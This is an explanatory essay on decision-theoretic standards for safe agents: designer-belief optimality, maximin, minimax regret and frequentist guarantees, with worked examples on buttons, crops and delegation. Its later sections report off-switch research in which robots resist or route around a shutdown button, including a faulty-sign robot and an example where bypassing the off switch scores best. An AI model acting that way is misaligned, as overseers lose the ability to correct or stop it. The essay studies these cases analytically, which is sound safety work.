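# Designer-belief optimality and worst-case guarantees as standards for safe agents

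## What are the standards, and how do they choose differently?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A thermostat is a very simple agent, and a language model allowed to run commands on a computer is a far more capable one. The people who build such a model would like to know whether it is safe before they switch it on, and they can mean at least two things by "safe". Designer-belief optimality means that no other design has a higher expected value, given everything the designers believe about the world and want from it. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that the agent will do acceptably well, or at least do no more than a stated amount of harm, in every one of a set of possible worlds.

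Both standards come from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. Around 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on a rule based on the average over possible worlds and another based only on the worst of them. Leonard Savage proposed a rule based on regret in 1951, as *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recounts. Everyday statistics adds another kind of guarantee, about how often a procedure goes wrong.

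### Policies, environments and regret

The agent acts, the world responds with an observation, and the agent acts again. The record of all actions and observations so far is the history. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, formalize this loop in a very general form. A policy gives the probability of each next action for every possible history, and an environment gives the probability of each next observation for every history and action. When a policy runs in an environment, the probability of any particular history is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

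A policy here is a complete plan, so choosing a policy includes choosing how to learn. Two examples are "press the button once, and never again if it hurts" and "gather evidence until noon, then give up".

Utility is a number that measures how good a history is. Kim and Lee add up the rewards in a history, give later ones less weight, and scale the total to lie between 0 and 1, but any sensible scoring will do. V(π, e) is the expected utility of policy π when e is the true environment, averaged over any randomness within e.

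Nobody knows which environment is the true one, so a prior gives each environment e in some set E a weight w(e), with the weights adding up to 1. The arithmetic is the same whether the prior is part of the agent's program or describes what the designers believe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the prior as the designers' beliefs.

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in E and has a weight above zero. Leike (2016), in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this assumption rather weak if E is large enough, for instance if it contains every environment that a computer could simulate. The research post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* argues that the assumption is strong for any agent that could exist, because such an agent cannot contain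 a model of a world bigger than itself, and so the true environment will usually be missing from E.

The last quantity is regret. Let V\*(e) be the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in environment e. The regret of π in e is V\*(e) − V(π, e), the expected utility lost by not knowing from the start that e is the true environment. Marklund and colleagues point out that because regret measures distance from the best policy, a policy can have substantial regret and still leave everyone better off. Regret alone does not distinguish a missed opportunity from a disaster, so they also want to know the baseline value, which is how things go if nobody deploys the agent.

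### Four rules

A policy is Bayes-optimal under a prior if it has the highest expected utility once the prior has done its weighting:

choose π to maximise Σ w(e) · V(π, e), summed over all e in E.

A policy is designer-belief optimal if it has the highest average utility across environments, weighted by the designers' own beliefs. The extreme theoretical case is AIXI, an agent that no computer could run, which is Bayes-optimal under a prior over all computable environments. Lim and Park (2026) observe in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that the policy with the highest average utility also has the lowest average regret, because the average of V\*(e), the best achievable utility in environment e, is the same for every policy.

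Maximin drops the weights and looks at the worst environment:

choose π to maximise the minimum of V(π, e) over all e in E.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* calls this "intentionally ultra-conservative". The rule is less extreme than that may sound. It assumes the worst environment is the true one, but V averages over chance outcomes within that environment.

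Minimax regret also looks at the worst case, but of regret:

choose π to minimise the maximum of V\*(e) − V(π, e) over all e in E.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how minimax regret differs from averaging. A mouse searches mazes for cheese, which in training is nearly always in the top-left corner. The policy "run to the corner" earns close to the best possible average because the mazes where it fails are rare. But its regret in those mazes is large, so a designer who minimises the largest regret has to reject it.

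The fourth standard is a frequentist guarantee, which limits how often something bad happens:

the probability of failure under π is at most δ in every e in E.

In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) build learning algorithms around a probabilistic guarantee. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with positive values meaning unacceptable. The algorithm a turns a batch of data D into a policy a(D). Without knowing the distribution that the data came from, the designer must ensure that Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance, such as 0.01. The probability is taken over the possible batches of data, so the guarantee applies to the procedure and not to any single policy it produces.

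They tested this on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. Across 200 trials, their algorithm never switched to a treatment policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. A similar standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

A limit on failures rules out some policies but does not rank the rest, so Thomas and colleagues combine it with an ordinary objective to maximise. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes, algorithms of this family return a solution only once the data provide enough evidence.

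### A panel with two buttons

Suppose an agent can press button A, press button B, or do nothing. One button gives +1, the other gives −100, and doing nothing gives 0. There are two environments, one in which A gives +1 and one in which B does, so the best possible result in each is +1.

| Choice | Utility if A is good | Utility if B is good | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | +1 | −100 | 101 |
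| Press B | −100 | +1 | 101 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For a Bayesian agent that gives probability p to A being good, pressing A has expected utility p − 100(1 − p), or 101p − 100. This is positive only when p is greater than 100/101, about 0.9901. At p = 0.99 the expected utility is −0.01, so the agent waits. Raising p by half a percentage point, to 0.995, makes it +0.495, so the agent presses.

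The value of p does not affect the choice of an agent that follows maximin. Each button has a worst case of −100 and waiting has a worst case of 0, so the agent waits, even if its designers are 99.9999% sure of button A. The minimax-regret agent also waits regardless of p, because waiting has a regret of 1 in either environment, while pressing the wrong button has a regret of 101. Tossing a coin to choose a button has an expected regret of 50.5, which is still worse than waiting.

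For the frequentist guarantee, let failure mean pressing the bad button. If an agent presses either button without evidence, it is certain to fail in the environment where the other button is good. So an agent held to this guarantee also waits until data have excluded one of the two environments.

The agent now gets data from a sensor that points to one of the buttons. Each reading is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. One policy is to read the sensor twice, press the button it indicates if both readings agree, and otherwise leave the panel alone. Whichever button is good, both readings are wrong with probability 0.01, so the policy meets the frequentist guarantee at δ = 0.01.

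The policy nonetheless does worse on average than leaving the panel alone. The agent gains 1 with probability 0.81 and loses 100 with probability 0.01, so its expected utility is −0.19 in both environments. The guarantee limits only the probability of failure, so whoever sets δ has to take the size of the loss into account. If the agent requires three matching readings, the chance of pressing the bad button falls to 0.001 and the expected utility rises to +0.629.

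With the same numbers, evidence whose error rate is known also changes the choices of the agents that follow the worst-case rules, though no prior did. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains how Wald brought data into the theory. The agent scores each plan for turning data into action by its average result across repeated samples, then applies its rule as before. With two readings, the maximin agent still waits, because a score of −0.19 is worse than the 0 it gets by waiting. With three readings, it presses when they all agree, because that plan averages +0.629 in both environments. The plan's largest regret is 0.371, against 1 for waiting, so the minimax-regret agent follows it too.

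How the Bayesian acts on the readings depends on its starting odds. If it starts at even odds, two readings for A bring the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988, which is just short of the threshold. A third reading for A takes it past the threshold. A Bayesian that starts at 9 to 1 in favour of A presses A after two readings for A, but needs four readings for B before it presses B.

In this example, the worst-case rules produce exactly the same behaviour as a Bayesian who starts from even odds. This happens because, as Lim and Park explain, a maximin or minimax-regret policy is typically Bayes-optimal under some "least favorable" prior, the one a hostile opponent would pick. That prior comes from the decision problem and need not reflect anyone's beliefs.

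### A case where maximin and minimax regret part

Maximin and minimax regret lead to the same choice about the panel because the best attainable result is +1 in both environments. Regret is then 1 minus utility, so maximizing the minimum utility also minimizes the maximum regret. Manski remarks that people sometimes confuse the two rules, but that the rules yield the same choice only in special cases.

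With different stakes, a risky act might yield +10 in a good environment and −1 in a bad one, while abstaining yields 0 in both. The maximin agent compares the worst outcomes, −1 for acting and 0 for abstaining, and abstains. The minimax-regret agent compares the largest regret from each choice, meaning the most it could fall short of the better choice. Acting falls short by 1 in the bad environment and abstaining falls short by 10 in the good one, so this agent acts.

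The minimax-regret agent acts regardless of how likely the good environment is. A Bayesian acts only if that probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At 1%, the expected utility of acting is −0.89, so the Bayesian abstains, while the minimax-regret agent still acts. Here minimax regret is less cautious than the Bayesian standard, but on the panel it is more cautious, since it keeps an agent from pressing at odds a Bayesian would accept. It is therefore not a milder kind of caution.

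This assumes the agent must choose one option outright. Manski considers a health planner who can split a population between two treatments but knows only upper and lower bounds on their average effects. Under maximin, the planner gives everyone the treatment with the better lower bound. Under minimax regret, the planner divides the population in proportions set by how much worse each treatment could turn out than the other. Applied to the risky act, Manski's formula has the agent act with probability 10/11, which lowers its largest regret from 1 to about 0.91.

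Whether a frequentist guarantee allows the act depends on what counts as failure. If a loss of 1 counts, the agent needs data before it acts, but if only losses of 50 or more count, it can act without any.

### What each standard takes as input

All four standards require a set of environments. Bayes-optimality also requires a prior, which gives a weight to every environment in the set, and utilities on a scale where averaging makes sense. The answer can depend on the third decimal place of a weight, as it did on the panel.

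Maximin and minimax regret don't use the weights; Lim and Park call them "fully prior-free". Designers can therefore express their uncertainty only through their choice of which environments to include in the set. If they add a third environment to the panel example, in which both buttons are bad and the sensor points at random, the maximin agent never presses, however many readings it takes, because any policy that sometimes presses has a negative expected utility in that environment. The minimax-regret agent may still press. If it takes ten readings and presses only when all ten agree, it will hardly ever press in the environment where both buttons are bad, and its largest regret is about 0.65, compared with 1 for waiting. To calculate regret, its designers also need V\*(e), the best attainable result in each environment.

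Manski describes the set as a list of "known unknowns". The list is subjective, though it should rest on credible theory and data, and decision theory does not cover possibilities left off it. If both buttons are bad but the designers listed only the two original environments, none of the four standards provides any guarantee.

A frequentist guarantee requires data, a definition of failure, a value for δ, and an assumption about how the data arise. In the panel example, the designers assumed that the sensor errs one time in ten and that its errors are independent. Suppose instead that the errors share a cause, such as a crossed wire, so that the three readings are always all right or all wrong. Each reading is still wrong one time in ten, but the chance of pressing the bad button is now 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 the designers thought they had proved.

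## Whose beliefs should an agent be judged by?

The Bayesian agent at the panel needed a probability that button A was the good one. That probability could come from the agent's program or from its designers' beliefs. Suppose the program contains 0.999, while the designers, who wired the panel in a hurry, would say 0.5. The agent presses A. The expected value of the press is about +0.9 under the program's probability and −49.5 under the designers' probability.

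### The prior inside the agent

The agent scores −49.5 under designer-belief optimality, which judges it by the designer's beliefs instead of its own. Judging an agent by its own prior would reveal little, because any program that correctly maximises expected utility under the prior it contains is optimal by that prior, however strange the prior may be. Marklund and colleagues argue in an appendix that a prior installed by designers is part of the algorithm being evaluated, so it cannot also be the standard for evaluating it. They want to know when a misaligned agent would cause a catastrophe, so they judge its policy by the beliefs of the designer or a third party.

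Plenty of research instead judges an agent by its own beliefs. *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation* (2024) takes the prior to encode the agent's initial knowledge and treats the environment as random "in the agent's mind". Marklund and colleagues had themselves, a few months earlier in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), modelled the environment as random because the agent does not know it. But *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) had already used the randomness to represent the designer's uncertainty. The formulas are the same on both readings, but a high average score under the agent's prior shows that the algorithm works well if its assumptions hold, while a high average under the designers' prior gives the designers a reason to switch the agent on.

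Marklund and colleagues trace the designers' uncertainty to two sources. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of how the world responds to actions. Specification uncertainty concerns what the designers could write down with enough time but haven't yet. For example, someone who knew exactly how a city's traffic behaves would still need months to turn that knowledge into a computer program, and before starting would not know which program was right. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers have only specification uncertainty about their own preferences, meaning that they could in principle write out what they want. This assumption is generous because it supposes that the preferences already exist.

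The designers' policy is uncertain too, because it depends on what they manage to put into the agent. Marklund and colleagues therefore average over the world, the preferences and the policy together, using beliefs held before the designers start thinking. The result is a score for a way of building agents. If a team plans to spend a week writing a reward function, the score averages over every reward function the team might write, including flawed ones.

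### The best program for a given machine

The idea of keeping the designers' probabilities outside the agent is at least thirty years old. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) describe the utility function as external to the agent and part of the problem its designer has to solve. A program may represent the utility function, but it doesn't have to. Russell and Subramanian score an agent by its average utility, weighted by the designer's probabilities p(E).

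A perfectly rational agent, in their sense, is the Bayes-optimal one. Russell and Subramanian point out that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time and the world does not wait. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the best move long after it has lost on the clock. They therefore ask for the best program that a particular machine M can run:

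choose program l to maximise Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E), summed over the environments E.

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results against a given population of grandmasters. An agent running such a program is called bounded-optimal.

Their smaller example is a mail-sorting machine, which must route each letter before the next one arrives. In it, one decision procedure takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5 on average, and another takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. Suppose the designers think the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slower procedure then finishes in time with probability 0.3 and has an expected value of 0.21, while the faster one finishes in time with probability 0.5 and has an expected value of 0.25. If the designers knew that letters never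 come less than 8 seconds apart, they would install the slower one. The designers use their beliefs about arrival times to choose a procedure, but neither procedure contains any such beliefs.

An agent can therefore be optimal by its designers' beliefs without holding those beliefs, or any beliefs at all. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) also has the designer start from a reward function, uncertainty about the environment and limits on computation. But this approach moves the computation from the agent to the designers, who have to search an astronomical number of programs. Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for simple machines like the mail sorter, but wrote that they were "not yet ready" to name the one for chess. For anything complicated, designers can use the standard to compare the few designs they have thought of, but they cannot show that they have found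 the best one.

### Acting on the human's probabilities

Another option is to have the agent consult human beliefs each time it acts. Abram Demski, a researcher in decision theory, proposed this in *Policy Alignment* (2018) as an alternative to value learning, in which an agent infers what people want and then pursues it according to its own beliefs. Let e be everything the robot knows at some moment, and let R(e) = a mean that the robot takes action a whenever it knows e. P is a probability and U a utility, with H for the human and R for the robot. A value learner chooses

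the a that maximises Σ P_R(s | R(e) = a) · U_H(s), summed over possible worlds s.

A policy-aligned robot chooses

the a that maximises Σ P_H(s | R(e) = a) · U_H(s).

The second formula differs from the first only in using the human's probabilities instead of the robot's. Demski admits that nobody can compute it directly, because the robot has no direct access to the human's probabilities or utilities. Demski calls any attempt to approximate it "policy alignment".

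One argument for the change is that a person's behaviour does not reveal their probabilities and utilities separately. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.2 and assigns a loss of 10 to getting wet and 1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Their expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 without the umbrella and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 with it. Someone else gives rain a probability of 0.5 and assigns losses of 4 and 1.6. The products are again 2 and 0.8, so the two people make the same choice. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker proved a general result of this kind, and Demski calls the shift from one description to the other "Jeffrey-Bolker rotation". The policy-aligned robot needs only the products. A value learner has to separate the utilities from the probabilities and discard the probabilities, but the human's choices alone do not determine how to separate them.

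In Demski's other argument, the robot and the human disagree about a plan. Given the evidence so far, the plan looks excellent by the robot's probabilities and terrible by the human's, and the decision has to be made before anyone can test which is right. The value learner carries out the plan, while the policy-aligned robot rejects it because it scores badly by the human's beliefs. Demski concedes that a good value learner might have prevented this situation, since people want a say in large decisions about their future.

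A commenter on the post objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even though its owner, who doesn't know that it knows them, would rather it didn't. Demski replied that the answer depends on how reliable the owner thinks the AI's beliefs about lotteries are. If the owner expects those beliefs to be right as often as the AI's confidence implies, the owner favours a policy of buying whenever the AI is sure, and the policy-aligned AI buys. If the owner thinks the AI tends to be deluded about lotteries, the owner has no reason to want the ticket.

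How much trust the owner needs depends on the stakes. For a 2-dollar ticket with a million-dollar prize, buying is worthwhile if the AI's claims to know the numbers are right more than once in 500,000 times. At the panel, the designers should let the agent decide for itself when to press only if they expect its judgement to be right more than 100 times in 101, the usual threshold. Designer-belief optimality therefore allows an agent to act on knowledge its designers lack, but only if they expect it to be reliable enough. A reliable agent will hold back if its designers have no good reason to believe it is reliable.

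The commenter was not fully persuaded, and suggested that an AI that does badly with the right utility function is simply bad at optimising. Demski answered that an agent can only optimise an expectation, which needs a prior, and that even if the prior happened to match the true universe exactly, people would still have no reason to trust it. They might reasonably conclude that the machine was overconfident and try to shut it down.

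### When an agent resists correction

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small model to try to settle whether a machine would let people switch it off. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. Its goal is to do what the human wants, but it is unsure what that is. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example in which a robot assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. Under the robot's prior, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to the customer, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, the customer says yes with probability 0.6, and the bookings that get a yes are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. With a more favourable prior, from −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5, only slightly more than the 40 from booking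 without asking.

All of these figures come from the robot's own prior. Neth shows that the argument also requires the robot to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and that it will learn the customer's actual preferences. Suppose the robot thinks it might mishear a yes as a no, or vice versa. With the range from −10 to 90, a mishearing rate of about 1.2% cancels the half-point advantage, and above that rate the robot books without asking. A more cautious decision rule does not reliably help, because agents that give extra weight to worst outcomes sometimes prefer to avoid information that might mislead them.

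*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that ignores its human because of one wrong sign in its program. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch model.) The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. It therefore values the risky path at 2 or 54, both more than 1, and takes it whatever the human conveys about θ. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ = 1. These games yield −50 each, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected payoff. The other games yield at most 2 each, so the expected payoff is negative whatever instructions the human gives.

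A shutdown button does not help if the robot treats the instruction to shut down as more evidence about θ, because the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from carrying on and shutting down is worth 0. Carey then hard-codes obedience to the button. When the human orders the safe path and then a shutdown, working robots bring 1 and faulty ones stop at 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the button works, it takes that route, and the average is negative again. Carey notes that a wrong prior produces the same failures as a wrong sign. Earlier theorems about deference do not apply, because they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about θ.

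The robot's beliefs do not include the one-in-ten chance of a wrong sign, and only someone outside the robot can hold that belief. Judged by the robot's beliefs, the hard-coded button is at best useless. Designers who admit that they make mistakes can see that the button raises the expected result from a loss to 0.9, at least where the robot cannot get around it. Designers who assigned zero probability to their own errors would also see no use for the button.

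*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) doubts that capable agents would behave this way. An agent that cares about human preferences would treat a request to shut down as credible evidence that carrying on risks something worse, so many such agents would welcome shutdown. On this view, agents need to be trained to have a special aversion to resisting only if one already assumes that they are disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. That seems right for an agent whose concern for people is intact, but Carey's wrong sign is a fault in that concern, and a shutdown button is meant to handle such faults.

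However, resistance is not always a fault by the designers' standard. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the human and the AI the same prior and payoffs but different information. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files. The AI can see whether the code suits version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the human knows which version is running.

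| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits for permission, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the AI instead runs version 1.0 code at once and asks only about version 2.0 code, the average rises to 1.75. So by the human's own prior, the best policy has the AI bypass the off switch half the time. Designers who want an AI that always defers have to value deference for its own sake, or doubt that they have built the AI correctly, as in Carey's game.

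### Beliefs that do not add up, and designers who disagree

So far the designers have had a single, consistent prior, but real people often don't. Suppose the panel's designers say that button A is good with probability 0.995 and, when asked separately about button B, that it is good with probability 0.02. Exactly one button is good, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.015. Pressing A is worth +0.495 by the first answer and −1.02 by the second, which implies that A is good with probability 0.98. The standard can't be applied until somebody decides which answer reflects what the designers really believe.

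Demski accepts that human beliefs are probably incoherent in this way, so a policy-aligned robot would have to separate real beliefs from mistakes, as a value learner must with preferences. Most alignment methods skip this problem for values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that several of the main ones assume a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Demski worries less about beliefs that are merely poor, because people who trust certain learning algorithms more than themselves would want the robot to run those algorithms and use the output. The robot also needs its own beliefs to estimate what the humans believe, and it will go wrong if the estimate is bad. But to fail this way it must misjudge what people think of the plan, which Demski considers a smaller danger than misjudging the plan's possible effects.

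Several designers can each be consistent and still disagree. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that divides a cake for Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this policy to an even split.

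A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal, by that principal's own beliefs, without being worse for another. Critch and Russell prove that a robot with fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot follow the cake policy. A Pareto-optimal robot has to multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal's prior gave to the robot's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her everything then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for an even split and 3 for giving everything to Bob. When the principals share the same beliefs, their relative weights stay the same, and the result reduces to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, in which the agent maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities.

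A Pareto-optimal robot behaves as if a coin toss had decided whether it is in a world where Alice's beliefs and utilities apply or one where Bob's do. The group therefore has something like a prior, but each possible world comes with its own utility function. This can make the agent cautious at the panel. If one designer is 99.9% sure of button A, the other is 99.9% sure of button B, and they have equal weight, the combined probability is 0.5 and the agent presses neither button, though either designer would have pressed one.

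The theorem does not determine what the starting weights should be. It also assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. The policy is evaluated at the moment of agreement. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, and Critch and Russell note that such arrangements depend on the principals being willing to honour them after the bets have settled.

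### Deciding when to delegate

A single principal with consistent beliefs still has to decide whether a given agent is good enough to use. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a decision problem for a principal who is uncertain about three properties of the agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it.

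The conditions for handing over every possible decision to an agent are very demanding. If the agent shares the principal's values, she should do so only if she "totally trusts" it, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she comes to expect at least t herself. If their values may differ, a further theorem shows that she should do so only if the agent shares every strict preference she has between two acts after learning what it believes and wants. An agent that meets this condition is already very nearly aligned with her.

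She can accept more disagreement when the set of decisions is narrower. Suppose she will have to take or refuse a single bet on rain, at odds she doesn't yet know, and has no idea whether it will rain. The agent's probability of rain will be either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks the agent is so underconfident that rain is certain if its probability is 0.6 and impossible if it is 0.4. She should let the agent choose whatever the odds, even though she would sometimes overrule it if she heard its forecast first.

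Herrmann and colleagues also give an example in which an adviser's better information doesn't make up for its different values. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and its owner can open it or leave it shut. Opening it is worth 2 on average. The adviser can look into another box and so rule out one of the three amounts. If the adviser had the owner's values, letting it decide would be worth 14/6, or about 2.33. But half the time the adviser adds 4 to every payoff from opening, and the other half it subtracts 3, so it opens some boxes that should stay shut and leaves shut some that should be opened. Delegating is then worth 23/12, or about 1.92, which is less than the 2 the owner can expect from opening the box without the adviser.

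Greater reach can instead make delegation worthwhile. In another of their examples, the owner has access to three boxes and the adviser has access to those three plus two better ones. With identical beliefs and values, and each box equally likely to come up, the owner averages 0.67 and the adviser 1.9. The owner would gain from delegating even if the adviser kept 1.2 each time. Greater reach can also make outcomes much worse if it gives the agent options more harmful than any the principal has. Their criterion weights that harm by the probability the principal assigns it, and sets no separate limit on how bad the result may be. They suggest that a principal who faces many small decisions could learn from experience which agents to use. Trial and error becomes less practical as the stakes rise, and for a single decision of great consequence she has to rely on the beliefs she already has.

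## What does decision theory say for and against each standard?

A principal who relies on her existing beliefs needs a reason to weigh outcomes by belief. Leonard Savage gave the best-known reason in 1954 by deriving probabilities from a person's choices.

### Consistent choices

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, revised from the 1954 edition), Savage considers a person choosing between acts. An act has a consequence in every possible state of the world, as carrying an umbrella has one consequence if it rains and another if it doesn't. Savage sets seven postulates for the person's preferences. One is that the person can rank any two acts, and that the rankings never run in a circle. Another is based on the "sure-thing principle". Under this principle, someone who would not prefer act f to act g after learning that it will rain, and still would not after learning that it will stay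 dry, should not prefer f before knowing the weather.

Savage proved that anyone who obeys all seven postulates chooses as if they assigned a probability to every state and a utility to every consequence, and maximised expected utility. Their preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, given Savage's assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state. The umbrella carriers' losses in the previous section did not have to meet that condition, so their choices could fit two different sets of probabilities.

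The postulates are open to dispute, and Daniel Ellsberg later described choices in which many thoughtful people violate the sure-thing principle. Someone who accepts all the postulates still has no guidance about which probabilities to hold. A designer who is 99.9% sure of button A and a colleague who is 99.9% sure of button B both satisfy them.

The sure-loss argument, also known as the Dutch book argument, reaches a similar conclusion through betting. Suppose people will buy or sell a ticket that pays 100 if some event happens, at a price of 100 times the probability they give the event. The designers whose probabilities for the two buttons added up to 1.015 would pay 99.50 for a ticket on A and 2 for a ticket on B. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend 101.50, collect 100 and lose 1.50 whichever button is good. If their probabilities added up to less than 1, they would lose money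 by selling both tickets instead. No set of these bets guarantees a loss for people whose prices follow the laws of probability.

Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, finds this argument unpersuasive because it assumes that somebody can force a person to take one side of every bet. He compares it to stopping a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars and insisting on first checking that no subset of the trades loses money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a method that inherently produces sure losses must be getting some answers wrong, even with good prior knowledge and unlimited computing power. That seems right, but it leaves open how large the losses are. The designers lose 1.50 on a pair of tickets because they are inconsistent, while an agent whose program gives probability 0.999 to the wrong button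 loses 100 despite being perfectly consistent.

### Policies that nothing dominates

Wald's complete class theorem starts from dominance and doesn't require bets or postulates about preference. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 6 | 0 |
| Millet | 1 | 3 |
| Maize | 2 | 1 |

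No single crop dominates another. But planting one-quarter of the field with rice and three-quarters with millet yields 2.25 in either kind of year, which dominates maize. If p is the probability of a wet year, maize has an expected value of 1 + p, rice 6p and millet 3 − 2p. Maize beats rice only if p is below 0.2, and it beats millet only if p is above 2/3, so no belief about the weather makes maize the best choice.

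The theorem generalises this. Every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior if there are finitely many environments, policies can be mixed, and a technical condition makes the best scores attainable. With infinitely many environments, an undominated policy may be only the limit of a sequence of Bayes-optimal policies.

We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its value in a wet year on one axis and its value in a dry year on the other. Mixing two policies gives the points on the straight line between them, so the policies and their mixtures form a convex shape. An undominated policy lies on the upper-right edge of this shape, where a straight line can be drawn through its point with every other policy on or below the line. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the prior weights. On the edge between rice and millet, that ratio is 3 to 5, so the probability of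 a wet year is 3/8.

However, an undominated rule can still be a bad one. Planting only rice is Bayes-optimal for any p above 3/8, so it is undominated even when the farmer lives in a desert. Steinhardt objects that the theorem identifies all the "local optima" without separating the good ones from the horrible ones, and that people who learn their rule is dominated do not learn which rule to adopt. This would not have troubled Wald, who introduced priors as mathematical tools and expressly declined to assume that a true one exists.

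One way to pick a prior is to give every environment the same weight, a rule named after Pierre-Simon Laplace. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that this rule can rank the same options differently depending on how the states are described. Suppose one option yields 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another yields 1 and 7. With equal weights, they are worth 5 and 4. If we instead describe the second state as two states with the same payoffs, each of the three states gets a weight of 1/3, and the options are worth 4 and 5.

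### The prior an opponent would choose

The worst-case rules provide another way to pick a prior. Imagine that an opponent controls the weather and wants the farmer to do badly. In one version of the game, the farmer commits to a field and the opponent then chooses the weather. In the other, the opponent commits to a probability of rain and the farmer then plants. Moving second looks like an advantage, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a finite game with mixing it makes no difference:

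max over π of [min over e of V(π, e)] = min over w of [max over π of Σ w(e) · V(π, e)].

If the farmer plants a share q of the field with rice and the rest with millet, the field yields 1 + 5q in a wet year and 3 − 3q in a dry year. The smaller yield is greatest when the two are equal, at q = 1/4, where both are 2.25. A farmer who knows the probability p of a wet year can expect 6p from rice or 3 − 2p from millet, and chooses the larger. The opponent minimises that larger value by choosing p = 3/8, where both crops have an expected yield of 2.25. So 3/8 is the least favourable prior, and the maximin field is Bayes-optimal under it.

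A Bayesian with that prior need not plant the maximin field, because at p = 3/8 every mixture of rice and millet has the same expected value, including a field of nothing but rice, which yields 0 in a dry year. Minimax regret selects a different field, with five-eighths rice. Rice falls short of the best crop by 3 in a dry year and millet falls short by 5 in a wet one, so this mixture has the smallest maximum regret, 1.875. The least favourable prior for regret is again 3/8, so the maximin and minimax regret fields have the same expected value under it.

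One can also use a least favourable prior to prove that a guarantee is the best available, as Savage does in an example. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and a player has to guess whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime. The player loses 8 for a wrong guess and may inspect one coin for a loss of 1. If the player inspects a coin at random and guesses that the odd coin is of the other kind, the guess is wrong one time in three, so the expected loss is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, in all six possible arrangements. To show that no plan can guarantee a lower expected loss, Savage gives the six arrangements equal weight. The average loss is then 4 for guessing without looking, 5 for looking and ignoring the result, and about 6.33 for guessing the same kind as the inspected coin. Since no plan averages below 3.67, every plan must have an expected loss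 of at least that much in some arrangement.

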